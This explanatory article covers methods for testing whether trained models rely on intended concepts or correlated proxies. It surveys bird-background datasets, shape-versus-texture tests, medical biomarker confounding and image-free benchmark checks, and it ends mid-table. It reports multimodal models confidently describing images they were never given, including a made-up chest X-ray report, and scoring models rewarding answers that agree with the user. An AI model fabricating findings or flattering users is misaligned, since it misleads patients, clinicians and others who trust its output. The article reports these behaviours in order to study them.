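# Checking whether a trained model has learned the intended concept or a correlated proxy

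## What is being checked, and why test accuracy cannot settle it

Developers train a machine-learning model on examples and then measure how often it answers correctly on new ones. A high score shows that the model has found a rule that works on data of that kind, but not which rule it has found. A classifier meant to recognise cows may respond to the grass they usually stand on, and it can score as well as one that recognises cows as long as the test photographs also come from pastures. Researchers have devised several kinds of check to tell whether a model relies on the intended concept or on a correlated feature such as the grass. They use these checks on image classifiers and on language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots.

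The standard illustration is Hans, a horse that the German mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out the answers to sums with its hoof and also seemed to read, know the calendar and recognise musical notes. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed in *Clever Hans* (1907) that the horse could do none of this. It watched the questioner's body and stopped tapping when the questioner's head moved slightly.

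In an ordinary performance the two explanations predict the same thing, because the questioner knows the answer. Pfungst therefore ran trials in which nobody present knew it. He alternated these with trials in which the questioner did, so that the difference could not be due to the horse being tired or unsettled. When Hans was shown cards with numbers on them, he tapped the right number in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it and in 8% of 49 trials when he did not. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst another, so that neither man knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right this way, and 29 of 31 when the two men repeated each sum knowing the total.

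That ruled out arithmetic but did not identify the real cue. Pfungst fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans answered 89% of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 6% of 35 when he could not. Von Osten's own, smaller blinders had given a less clear result. In 39 of 108 trials, nobody could tell whether Hans had looked around the edge, and he answered 72% of those correctly. Counting them as trials without sight, as von Osten did, would suggest that Hans did not need to see the questioner.

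Pfungst then watched von Osten closely and found the movements. After asking a question, a questioner leaned slightly forward, which made Hans start tapping. When the count reached the expected number, the questioner involuntarily jerked his head up, which made Hans stop. Finally, Pfungst made the movements on purpose. He asked for three plus four but kept still until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14 times.

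Most checks on trained models use a version of one of these methods. Researchers construct inputs on which the intended concept and the proxy call for different answers, remove the suspected cue, or add it deliberately and see whether the output follows. More than a century after the tests on the horse, *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) still uses it as the standard example in a survey of the same fault in machine learning.

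### The terms

The *intended concept* is the property that developers want the model's output to depend on, such as the animal in a photograph. A *proxy* is a feature that correlates with the intended concept in the training data but is not part of it, such as the grass around the animal. A *spurious correlation* is the statistical link between the proxy and the correct label in a dataset. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that relies on a proxy and fails on inputs where the proxy or the concept appears without the other.

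*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes spurious correlations, which are in the data, from shortcuts, which are in the model. A dataset can therefore contain a spurious correlation that a given model does not use. The paper also points out that whether a correlation is spurious depends on the task. If the task were to sort bird photographs by habitat, the background would be the concept and the bird the proxy. Some spurious correlations exist in the world, since waterbirds do spend more time on water. Others come from how the data was collected, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature.

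A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is tested or used on. Shifts often reveal shortcuts. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe a classifier that detected pneumonia successfully in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and could make a reasonably good guess from that hospital's usual rate of pneumonia.

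*Activations* are the numbers a network computes internally while processing an input. Some checks use them instead of the model's answers.

Other writers use other names for much of this. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares correction methods that researchers developed separately under names such as shortcut learning, simplicity bias and Clever Hans.

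### A thousand photographs of birds

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 photographs, 500 of waterbirds and 500 of landbirds, and 95% of each class appear on their usual background. (Waterbirds, a dataset widely used in this research, has the same structure.) One classifier uses only the background and always identifies it correctly. Another uses only the bird and has a 5% error rate on every combination of bird and background.

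| Group | Photographs | Background reader | Bird reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 475 | 100% | 95% |
| Waterbird on land | 25 | 0% | 95% |
| Landbird on land | 475 | 100% | 95% |
| Landbird on water | 25 | 0% | 95% |
| All | 1,000 | 95% | 95% |

The overall scores are equal. The background reader gets all of the 950 usual photographs right and all of the 50 exceptions wrong, while the bird reader's errors fall on both alike. What separates them is *worst-group accuracy*: accuracy on the combination of label and proxy value where the model does worst. If *g* stands for such a combination, *y* for the correct label and *f(x)* for the model's answer to photograph *x*, then

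$$\text{worst-group accuracy}(f) = \min_{g}\; P\big(f(x) = y \mid x \text{ belongs to } g\big).$$

It is 0% for the background reader and 95% for the bird reader. The plain average over the four groups, which Ye and colleagues list alongside it, is 50% and 95%, respectively.

Worst-group accuracy has two practical weaknesses, both visible in the table. The rare groups are small, which makes their accuracies noisy, and the lowest of several noisy figures tends to be too low. In a group of 25 photographs, a single photograph changes the accuracy by four percentage points. More seriously, someone must have thought of the background and labelled it in every picture. A model with high worst-group accuracy for backgrounds may still depend on a feature nobody labelled, such as the photographer's signature.

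### When the correlation is perfect

The comparison above depends entirely on the 50 exceptions. Suppose instead that every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land, in both the training and test data, and that the bird reader makes no errors. The bird and the background then indicate the same label in every photograph that could be drawn from this source, so both classifiers are always correct, and any measure computed from their answers is the same for both. A larger test set would not distinguish the classifiers. Worst-group accuracy would not either, because two of the four groups are empty and both classifiers score 100% on the other two.

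If the bird reader keeps its 5% error, the background reader outscores it on the test, 100% to 95%. A developer who chose by test score would then discard the model that had learned the intended concept.

Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures arranged the same way, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer matched shape, because it had learned the positions. Geirhos and colleagues note that the network could also have solved the task by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller, and that nothing in the training data indicated whether its developers intended it to use shape, position or pixel count.

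A perfect correlation can be as spurious as a partial one. Steinmann and colleagues criticise an early version of the survey by Ye and colleagues for defining a correlation as spurious only where the proxy does not predict the label. Steinmann and colleagues have the stronger argument, because a developer has the least warning when the proxy is perfect.

Fresh data from elsewhere will show whether the model learned the concept or the proxy only if the two diverge there, and they may not. Ye and colleagues cite work by DeGrave and colleagues on medical models that rely on spurious cues and can still look accurate on external test sets. The developer needs either photographs in which bird and background don't match, found or made for the purpose, or evidence from inside the model. Internal evidence can have the same problem. A probe, which is a small classifier trained to predict a property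 from a model's activations, may pick up the background if every photograph used to train it shows a waterbird on water or a landbird on land.

### Encoding a concept and using it

People who say that a model "has learned" a concept may mean that the model encodes the concept, that it uses the concept, or that it uses the concept instead of the proxy. Each claim needs different evidence, and a toy calculation shows how much the three claims can differ.

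A hypothetical network computes two numbers from each photograph, *b* and *a*. *b* is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and *a* is +1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. The network takes a weighted sum of the two and answers "waterbird" if the sum is above zero.

If the total is just *a*, the network encodes the bird, in the sense that one can recover *b* from its activations without error. But the network uses only the background to produce its answers.

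Suppose the total is instead *b* + 2*a*. The bird now affects the total, which on a water background is 3 for a waterbird and 1 for a landbird. But both totals are above zero, and the answer still follows the background in all four groups. So the network "uses" the bird if we judge by the total, which serves as a measure of confidence, but not if we judge by the answer.

With 2*b* + *a*, the answers are right in all four groups, so worst-group accuracy is 100%, but the background still affects the total. If blur lowers *b* from 1 to 0.3 in a picture of a waterbird on land, the total is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, and the network answers "landbird". A test containing only clear photographs would not reveal this error.

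The network uses the bird instead of the background only if the total leaves out *a* entirely. To support that claim, an experimenter needs two results: the output changes when the bird is changed and the background is held fixed, and it stays the same when the background is changed and the bird is held fixed. Pfungst likewise ran both kinds of test. He varied what the questioner knew while keeping the same kind of questions, and he varied the questioner's movements without regard to the right answer.

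The same caution applies to proxies. According to theoretical work that Ye and colleagues review, networks often learn a proxy early in training and retain traces of it in their activations even after they have learned features that generalise. Finding information about the background in a model's activations is therefore a reason to test for a shortcut, but it does not prove that the model uses one.

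### Why training favours proxies

Standard training adjusts a model to reduce its average error on the training examples, and nothing in that objective prevents the model from using the proxy. A model that learned only the background would already be right on 950 of 1,000 photographs like those above, and the remaining 50 would contribute little to the average. A large network can also memorise the exceptions one by one, which brings its training error to zero without learning anything general about birds. Steinmann and colleagues mention this as one reason models with very many parameters can be more prone to shortcuts.

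Which feature a network learns also depends on which is easier to extract. Ye and colleagues describe a "simplicity bias" in which networks trained in the usual way tend to learn simple patterns first, sometimes to the exclusion of complex ones that predict the label better. A stretch of blue is simpler than the shape of a bill, and once the simple feature accounts for most labels, less error is left to drive the learning of the other. Geirhos and colleagues compare this to the "principle of least effort" in linguistics, the observation that speakers shorten words where they can. Which features are easy to extract depends on the network's design. The network that learned the positions of stars and moons was fully connected, meaning that every unit in a layer receives input from every unit in the layer before. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the picture,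 could not have taken that shortcut.

A proxy may also be the more reliable guide to the label within the training data. If the bird reader has an error rate of 10% instead of 5%, it disagrees with the background reader on 140 of the 1,000 photographs: 95 ordinary ones where it misreads the bird, and 45 exceptions where it reads the bird correctly. A rule based only on these two readings would score highest by following the background whenever they disagreed, which means ignoring the bird.

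D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this kind of case a structural failure, because the best possible score on the training distribution requires the proxy. They argue that structural failures are only part of the problem. When both error rates are 5%, as in the table, the two readings are equally accurate, so accuracy does not favor either one. They call this underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified when it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. Which model it returns may then depend on arbitrary details such as the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training.

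To test for this, D'Amour and colleagues trained groups of models by nearly identical procedures and compared them on "stress tests", inputs designed to probe one particular behaviour. Fifty image classifiers that differed only in their random seed scored 75.9% on the ordinary test, give or take 0.11 of a point. In every application they examined, from medical images to text, they found signs that models with matching ordinary scores behaved differently on the stress tests. In genetics, they built 1,000 models to predict eye pressure from genetic variants, each using a different choice among variants that nearly always occur together. The models performed about equally well on British test data. Their performance varied far more on data from non-British people, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.135, so a model's rank on the British data was a poor guide to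 its rank on the other data.

If one trained model passes a check, another may therefore still fail it, even if the same team trained both with the same code and data. Larger datasets and models do not seem to solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues observed in 2020 that large datasets still contain systematic biases. The later survey extends this point to language models, where the scoring models used in training may give higher scores to long answers, or to answers that agree with the user, whether or not they are correct. Ye and colleagues conclude from the existing literature that adding parameters will not remove such biases and could make them worse.

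## Test cases in which the concept and the proxy disagree

Measuring worst-group accuracy depends on photographs in which the background doesn't match the bird, and ordinary data contains few of them. Researchers therefore build *conflict tests*, which are sets of inputs for which the intended concept and a named proxy lead to different answers. They either create these inputs by recombining images or search for them in real data. A related test removes the evidence for the concept and measures how often the model still answers correctly.

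### Putting objects on new backgrounds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset by placing birds from one existing collection on land or water scenes from another. They labelled each bird as a waterbird or a landbird, and put most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

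They then trained a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, in the usual way. On new images, its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. It classified every training image correctly, including the 56 exceptions, so a conflict test has to use images the model has not seen.

Average accuracy was a poor indicator of worst-group accuracy. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, average accuracy fell by 3.5 points, to 93.8%, while worst-group accuracy fell by 53 points, to 6.7%. Training to minimise the worst group's error instead of the average error raised worst-group accuracy to 86.0%, but this method needs a background label for every training image.

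Accuracy measured on small groups can be quite noisy. Waterbirds has 5,794 test images, according to *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023). If they had the same proportions as the training set, about 68 would show a waterbird on land, and an accuracy of 60% measured on 68 images has a standard error of about six points. The real test set has a different mix, but worst-group accuracy is still less certain than average accuracy. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports a worst-group accuracy of 70.65 ± 3.32% and an average accuracy of 98.08 ± 0.20% for a normally trained model.

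The result also depends on which birds are in the group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that changing the mix of species within the rare groups noticeably lowered the worst-group accuracy of most methods. One method that had done very well on the original dataset lost about 34.7%. A model can therefore classify the waterbirds in the test correctly and still fail on other waterbirds against the same background.

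Researchers have also used Waterbirds to test models that never saw its training set. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pictures with accompanying text, scores how well a text fits a picture, so it can classify a photograph by comparing it with the name of each class. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that CLIP correctly classified 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% of those on land, and 99.1% of landbirds on land but 90.5% of those on water. CLIP must have learned this dependence on backgrounds from its own, much larger training set.

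A model may fail on a bird pasted onto a new scene because the image looks unnatural. In Waterbirds every image is a composite, so this affects all four groups alike. It becomes a problem when a tester compares composites with untouched photographs.

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) designed a control for it in *Noise or Signal*. They grouped some classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into nine broad ones such as dog, bird, vehicle and fish, with 450 test images each, and called the result ImageNet-9. They then used a program to separate each object from its background and made several versions of each picture. One version puts the object on a background from another picture of the same class, for example a dog on another dog's lawn. Another uses a background from a randomly chosen class. A third shows only the background, with pieces of it covering the place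 where the object was.

The table gives the results for two networks of the same design, one trained on all of ImageNet and one only on pictures from the nine classes.

| Test images | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a same-class background | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a random-class background | 76.3% | 75.6% |
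| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |

For the network trained on all of ImageNet, accuracy falls by 19.9 points between the original photographs and the random backgrounds. But 13.9 of those points disappear even when the new background is of the right class, so they probably reflect the cutting and pasting, or the loss of the particular scene. Xiao and colleagues count only the rest as reliance on the background:

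$$\text{background gap} = \text{accuracy on same-class backgrounds} - \text{accuracy on random-class backgrounds}.$$

The gap was 6.0 points for the network trained on all of ImageNet and 14.3 for the one trained on nine classes, although their scores on ordinary photographs were almost the same. Across all the models, the gap was 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 after training on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues examined whether the number of classes or the amount of data explained the difference, and found no evidence that either did.

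Background-only accuracy measures how much a model can infer about the label when the object is missing. Guessing would give 11% accuracy. The network that scored 43.6% on backgrounds alone still recognised 75.6% of objects on random backgrounds, so the background often did not determine its answer when the object was visible.

Both figures are averages over arbitrary backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most misleading backgrounds, and for 87.5% of the objects they found one that made the model name the background's class instead of the object's. Trying more backgrounds can only raise that percentage, so it reflects what could happen on an unlucky picture and is a poor measure of typical performance.

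Using the background can be reasonable, as when a model relies on the water because the bird is blurred. When Xiao and colleagues trained a network on random backgrounds, its accuracy on random-background test images rose by 17.3 points, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell. A background gap therefore measures how much a model relies on the background. Whether that reliance is a fault depends on where people will use the model and whether the background will still correlate with the object there.

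The effect also appears in models later than those of 2020. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 models on backgrounds graded by their distance from the object, rather than sorted into right and wrong. They cut the objects out of ImageNet photographs and filled the holes with software, leaving 1,137 empty scenes, and then inserted objects from 918 classes. They measured an object's distance from a scene as the distance between its class and the class of the original object, averaged over ten trained classifiers.

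All 35 models, including CLIP, became less accurate as the distance grew, losing about 9 to 19 points between the closest and most distant pairings. The drop persisted when Bersch and colleagues controlled for the object's size, its position and the visible edges around it, so bad pasting does not explain it. Even with no object in the picture, six representative models correctly named the missing object's class for 13.3% of the scenes on average.

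However, the curves looked different when Bersch and colleagues measured distance by the meaning of the class names or by a taxonomy. Accuracy also rose with distance on a minority of backgrounds, more often places made or used by people. The finding is about visual similarity as classifiers represent it, and does not extend to every kind of oddness a person might notice in a picture.

### Looking for exceptions in real photographs

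A tester can avoid pasting by using photographs in which the concept and the proxy already disagree. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) does this with CounterAnimal, a collection of animal photographs in two groups. One group shows each animal in a common setting, and the other shows it in an unusual but plausible one, such as polar bears on grass, an example given in *SwordBench* (2026). The test measures how much accuracy falls from the common group to the unusual one.

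Wang and colleagues report that CLIP models did notably worse on the unusual group, whatever their design and training data, while the same backgrounds had little influence on models trained on ImageNet. This went against a common view that CLIP models are more robust. They argue that earlier test sets overstated CLIP's robustness because their makers had chosen the images with ImageNet-trained models in mind. They also found that larger models and better training data helped.

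The same criticism applies to CounterAnimal in reverse. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, describe its two groups as split according to CLIP's accuracy. If so, the split itself causes some of CLIP's drop in accuracy, and a model that makes different mistakes will look better. *From What to How* (2025) used other test images, including some based on 50 known artefacts of particular datasets, and found CLIP more robust to spurious cues than linear classifiers. These results do not support a general ranking of the two kinds of model, because each test measures robustness to the proxies that its makers selected.

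Real photographs also differ in more than their backgrounds. An animal in an unusual place may be further away, partly hidden or in a different pose. According to *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025), CLIP's drop in accuracy on CounterAnimal remains even with the background replaced by plain grey and the picture cropped to the animal. The background therefore cannot fully explain the drop.

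Agarwal and colleagues tried to estimate the background's share of CLIP's errors. They blocked CLIP's access to one region of a photograph at a time and measured how much its score for the chosen class fell. They counted a wrong answer as background-driven if the regions that mattered most lay in the background. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the common photographs and 46.6% of the unusual ones. Background-driven errors made up 6.23% and 7.26% of these mistakes, or about 2.0% and 3.4% of all photographs in each set. By this measure, the background explains less than 1.5 points of the 14.5-point difference in error rates. In most of the errors, CLIP confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

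This probably understates the background's role. If the usual scenery helps CLIP tell a jaguar from a cheetah, CLIP may choose wrongly when it has to rely on the animal alone. The method would then count that mistake as a confusion between animals.

To vary only the background, Agarwal and colleagues used an image-editing model to put each of 1,650 objects into 20 different settings. On average, CLIP's accuracy was 23.78 points lower on the edited images than on the original photographs. The drop was almost zero for some classes and more than 50 points for others. Because the original photographs were unedited, some of the drop may come from the editing rather than the new backgrounds. ImageNet-9 separates these effects by including edited images whose new backgrounds come from the same class.

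Natural exceptions can also be used to test a model trained on data in which the correlation is perfect. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) uses pairs of similar animals from CounterAnimal. In training, each animal appears on only one background, for example one on snow and the other on grass. Most of the test photographs swap the backgrounds, so a model that has learned the background will get them wrong.

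#### Cues in multimodal language models

Multimodal language models accept images as well as text, so a user can ask one whether a picture contains a fire hydrant. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) tests such models on photographs sorted into four groups, according to whether they contain the object and whether they contain a suspected cue, such as a road.

They first ask GPT-4, a language model, for things that often appear near the object, and filter its suggestions. An object-detection program then scores every photograph for the presence of each cue. Hosseini and colleagues show the model the 50 or 100 photographs with the highest score and as many with the lowest, and ask in three different wordings whether the object is there. This gives two measures:

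$$\text{recognition gap} = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{object, cue}) - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{object, no cue})$$

$$\text{false-alarm gap} = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{no object, cue}) - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{no object, no cue})$$

Photographs that contain the object can show whether a model misses it in unusual settings, but not whether the model reports it when it is absent. Llama-3.2, for example, recognised fire hydrants 96% of the time in street scenes and 83% in unusual places such as a warehouse. When there was no hydrant, it reported one seven times more often in street scenes than in random pictures.

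The next table gives the averages for COCO, a set of photographs of everyday scenes. For each kind of object, Hosseini and colleagues used the cue with the largest gap.

| Model | Object present: "yes" with cue | Object present: "yes" without cue | Object absent: "yes" with cue | Object absent: "yes" without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
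| Llama-3.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

The newest of the five models is the nine-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, from February 2026, so the table gives little evidence about the largest current models. It has the smallest recognition gap of the five on COCO, but on the ImageNet photographs its gap is 13.8 points, compared with 6.7 for the older Qwen2-VL.

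Choosing the cue with the largest gap also exaggerates the result. Suppose a model recognises an object 90% of the time, and 20 independent cues have no effect on it. With 100 photographs in each group, the largest of the 20 gaps would be expected to be about eight points by chance. Hosseini and colleagues compared their gaps with a random baseline and concluded that the signals were real, but they warn against using the results to compare models directly. The averages in the table are still likely to be too high.

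The researchers also removed the object from each photograph by deleting the parts of the model's input that corresponded to it. Qwen2-VL still reported the object in 35.3% of the COCO photographs with the cue and in 15.1% of those without it. Inputs altered this way are unlike anything in normal use, which may explain why both rates were high but does not explain the difference between them. Warnings had little effect. When the researchers told Qwen2-VL which cue was the most misleading, its recognition gap on a set of difficult ImageNet pictures was 8.1 points, compared with 6.2 without the warning.

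All the tests so far require someone to name the proxy. Hosseini and colleagues use GPT-4 for much of that work, but their method can still find only cues that GPT-4 suggests and the detection program can identify. They had to exclude "sunlight", for instance, because the program cannot detect it reliably.

### Comparing patients within subgroups

In medicine, existing records often include cases in which the concept and the proxy disagree. If a tester suspects that a pneumonia classifier has learned to identify the hospital, and knows where each scan was taken, they can compare patients with and without pneumonia from the same hospital. A model that recognises only the hospital can do no better than guess between them. DeGrave and colleagues showed that scans from a new hospital are a less dependable check.

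In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (*Nature Biomedical Engineering*, March 2026), Dawood, Branson and colleagues applied this kind of check to models that predict a tumour's molecular features, or biomarkers, from a microscope image of the tissue. Such predictions could be faster and cheaper than laboratory tests. The study covered more than 8,000 patient samples of breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancer.

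One of the biomarkers is a mutation in the gene BRAF. It often occurs with microsatellite instability (MSI), a condition in which short repeated stretches of DNA change length because the cell fails to repair copying errors. If MSI leaves visible traces in the tissue, a model can learn to predict a BRAF mutation whenever it detects them.

An invented example shows how testing within subgroups exposes this. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 tumours have MSI, and 120 of these have a BRAF mutation. Among the 800 without MSI, only 40 have the mutation. A model that predicts the mutation exactly when a tumour has MSI will be right about 880 of the 1,000 tumours. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random tumour with the mutation above a random one without it (counting a tie as half), is 0.83. Within either subgroup, the model gives every tumour the same prediction, so its AUROC is 0.5, no better than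 guessing.

Plain accuracy would be misleading here. The model always answers "no mutation" for the 800 tumours without MSI, so it is right 95% of the time, more often than overall, yet it misses all 40 mutated tumours. A test within subgroups therefore needs a measure on which a model that always gives the same answer scores poorly.

In the Warwick study, accuracy fell substantially when the researchers looked only at tumours with MSI or only at high-grade breast cancers, according to Technology Networks' *AI Cancer Tools Risk "Shortcut Learning"*. The Pathologist's *Are AI models cheating in biomarker predictions* reports that performance often depended on related biomarkers, tumour grade or the overall number of mutations.

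Doctors already have the grade, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the tissue looks, so the researchers tested how well grade alone could predict a biomarker. For certain tasks, grade gave an accuracy score of around 75%, and the AI systems reached just over 80%. This comparison limits how much the models can add for a clinic. It does not prove that they use grade, since two methods can reach similar scores from different features. Evidence of that would have to come from results within a single grade.

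A fall in performance within subgroups can have other causes. Tumours that all have MSI may look more alike, which would make BRAF mutations harder to find even for a model that had learned the right signs, and a subgroup has fewer patients, so its figures are noisier. The practical objection to the models holds whatever the cause. The correlation between BRAF and MSI is real biology and can be useful as a rough guide, but for a doctor who already knows that the tumour has MSI, a prediction based on MSI adds no information about BRAF.

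### Asking the question without the image

Developers often measure how well multimodal models understand images with benchmarks made up of questions about pictures. Most of these questions have no proxy label that a tester could use to sort them. In *Mirage*, a preprint from Stanford University, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) used a cruder test that needs no such label. They sent the models the questions without the images. A model that still does well must be using something else, such as the wording of the question, general knowledge or a memory of the benchmark. The test can detect reliance on any of these, but it does not show which of them the model used.

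Their first experiment measured how often models noticed that the image was missing. They wrote 200 questions in 20 subject areas, from radiology to bird identification, and had GPT-5 judge the replies. A reply counted as a "mirage" if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any doubt. They tested 12 models, according to Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings*. On average, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time. Asked about a chest X-ray that was not attached, GPT-5 wrote a structured report and concluded that there was no acute abnormality. When the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time.

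A model that invents an image when there is none may still use a real one properly. To find out what missing images mean for benchmark results, Asadi and colleagues ran four models from 2025, among them GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Pro, on six benchmarks, with and without images. They define

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}} \times 100\%.$$

The models' average scores were between 70% and 80%. Scores on individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks at the upper end.

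These percentages look worse than they are because the formula doesn't correct for guessing. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions. A model that guessed at random without the image and got 70% right with it would have a mirage score of 71%. On MicroVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 got 43.8% right without images and 61.5% with them, which also gives 71%. Subtracting the 20% expected from guessing among five options from both figures lowers the score to 57%, which is still a large share.

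Asadi and colleagues also state that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was higher than the gain from adding them, but other numbers in the preprint contradict this. Gemini-3-Pro answered 32.1% of the MicroVQA questions correctly without images and 68.8% with them, a gain of 36.7 percentage points.

In a further experiment that does not depend on the mirage score, the researchers trained a small language model that cannot process images on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large benchmark of questions about chest X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading multimodal models in the comparison and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned regularities in how the questions and answers were written, so a high score on this benchmark is no evidence that a model can read an X-ray. Ordinary training does not prevent a model from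 ignoring the image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) points out that such a model can achieve almost as low a training error as one that uses the image.

How a tester withholds the image affects the result. People who build benchmarks often look for questions that need no image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 did worse with that instruction than when they left the image out without saying so, on all three benchmarks they compared. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, the model did better with the instruction in 5 subjects and worse in 23. The usual check will therefore miss some questions that models can answer without the image. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model works in a different mode when it assumes an image is there, but they say they have not examined the mechanism.

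*Detect Before You Leap* (2026) describes a variant in which the model receives a blank picture, random noise or a picture unrelated to the question. This is closer to a real user mistake, and it rules out the explanation that the model is only responding to an empty attachment. The test measures how often the model answers without expressing doubt.

It is harder to tell whether a model ignored an image it did receive. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that the answer alone does not show this, and that one has to infer it by comparing the model's answers with and without the image. If both answers are correct, the model may have used the image, the text, or both.

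The informative questions are those that the model gets wrong without the image, because the text leads it to one answer and the image supports another. Asadi and colleagues built sets of these questions from three benchmarks by removing every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. About a quarter of each benchmark remained.

The models' accuracy with images on these remaining questions differed greatly between benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, they still got 67–73% right, so they were clearly using the images, even though they could answer nearly half of the full benchmark without them. On MicroVQA, their accuracy fell from 61–69% to 15–23%, about what guessing would give. The mirage scores alone would not have shown this difference.

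Many of the 77% of questions that the procedure removed from MicroVQA may have been good ones, because at least one of three models guessing independently among five options would be right on 49% of questions by luck. The remaining questions are also those on which these particular models guessed badly, so Asadi and colleagues caution against using the resulting scores as absolute figures or for comparison with other models.

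In medicine, the text that accompanies an image can be legitimate evidence, just as a background can. A good doctor would consider a patient's age and symptoms, which make some diagnoses more likely. But the benchmarks are supposed to measure what a model gets from the image, and a correct answer based on the text doesn't show that. The image also adds much more in some subjects than in others, raising accuracy by between 1.2 and 77.3 percentage points across the ten domains in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*. A developer who wants to know whether a model reads chest X-rays therefore has to test it with the chest X-rays withheld, because a good result on street scenes would not show that it does.

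## Texture or shape: measuring which cue an image classifier uses

A tester can replace an image's background without changing the object, but the object itself has several cues that normally appear together. A photograph of a cat shows its outline, ears, eyes, fur and colouring, and a classifier that responded only to the fur would get nearly all such photographs right. If the developers want it to recognise cats by their form, fur is a proxy, just as a grass background is. From 2018 onwards, the prevailing view was that networks trained on ImageNet respond mainly to texture. That view came largely from one conflict test, and researchers now dispute both the test and the conclusion.

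### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated the two cues with style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another. (CNNs are convolutional neural networks.) One of their images has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. Labelling it "cat" counts as a shape decision, and labelling it "elephant" counts as a texture decision. Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* describes others of their images, such as a bear made of aluminium cans and an aeroplane filled with overlapping clock faces.

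Given only a patch of elephant skin, a ResNet-50 assigned "Indian elephant" a probability of 81.4%. Given an image of a cat with the texture of elephant skin, it assigned 63.9% to Indian elephant, 26.4% to indri (a lemur) and 9.6% to black swan, which left about 0.1% for all other classes, including every kind of cat.

The usual summary of many such images is the shape bias:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{shape decisions}}{\text{shape decisions} + \text{texture decisions}}.$$

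Suppose a network classifies 1,000 of these images and assigns the shape's label to 150, the texture's label to 450, and some other label to the remaining 400. Its shape bias is 150/600, or 25%.

In the original experiment, people chose the shape almost every time over hundreds of images, while all four networks tended to choose the texture, according to Quanta Magazine. Geirhos and Michaelis then trained another ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet redrawn with style transfer, so that texture no longer identified the object. This network learned to use shape, which shows that the design of the networks did not force the earlier result.

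Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, got a similar result with simpler pictures. They filled each of 40 object silhouettes with the surface texture of a different object and showed them to VGG-19, an older convolutional network. Its first choice matched the shape for only 5 of the 40. On average, the network ranked the correct shape label 209th. A random ordering of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would put it at about 500th, so the shape did have some influence. It had more influence for rigid, man-made objects than for animals, where texture mattered more.

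### What the ratio hides

The shape bias leaves out every answer that matches neither cue. Here is the network from the example next to a second invented one:

| Network | Shape label | Texture label | Neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
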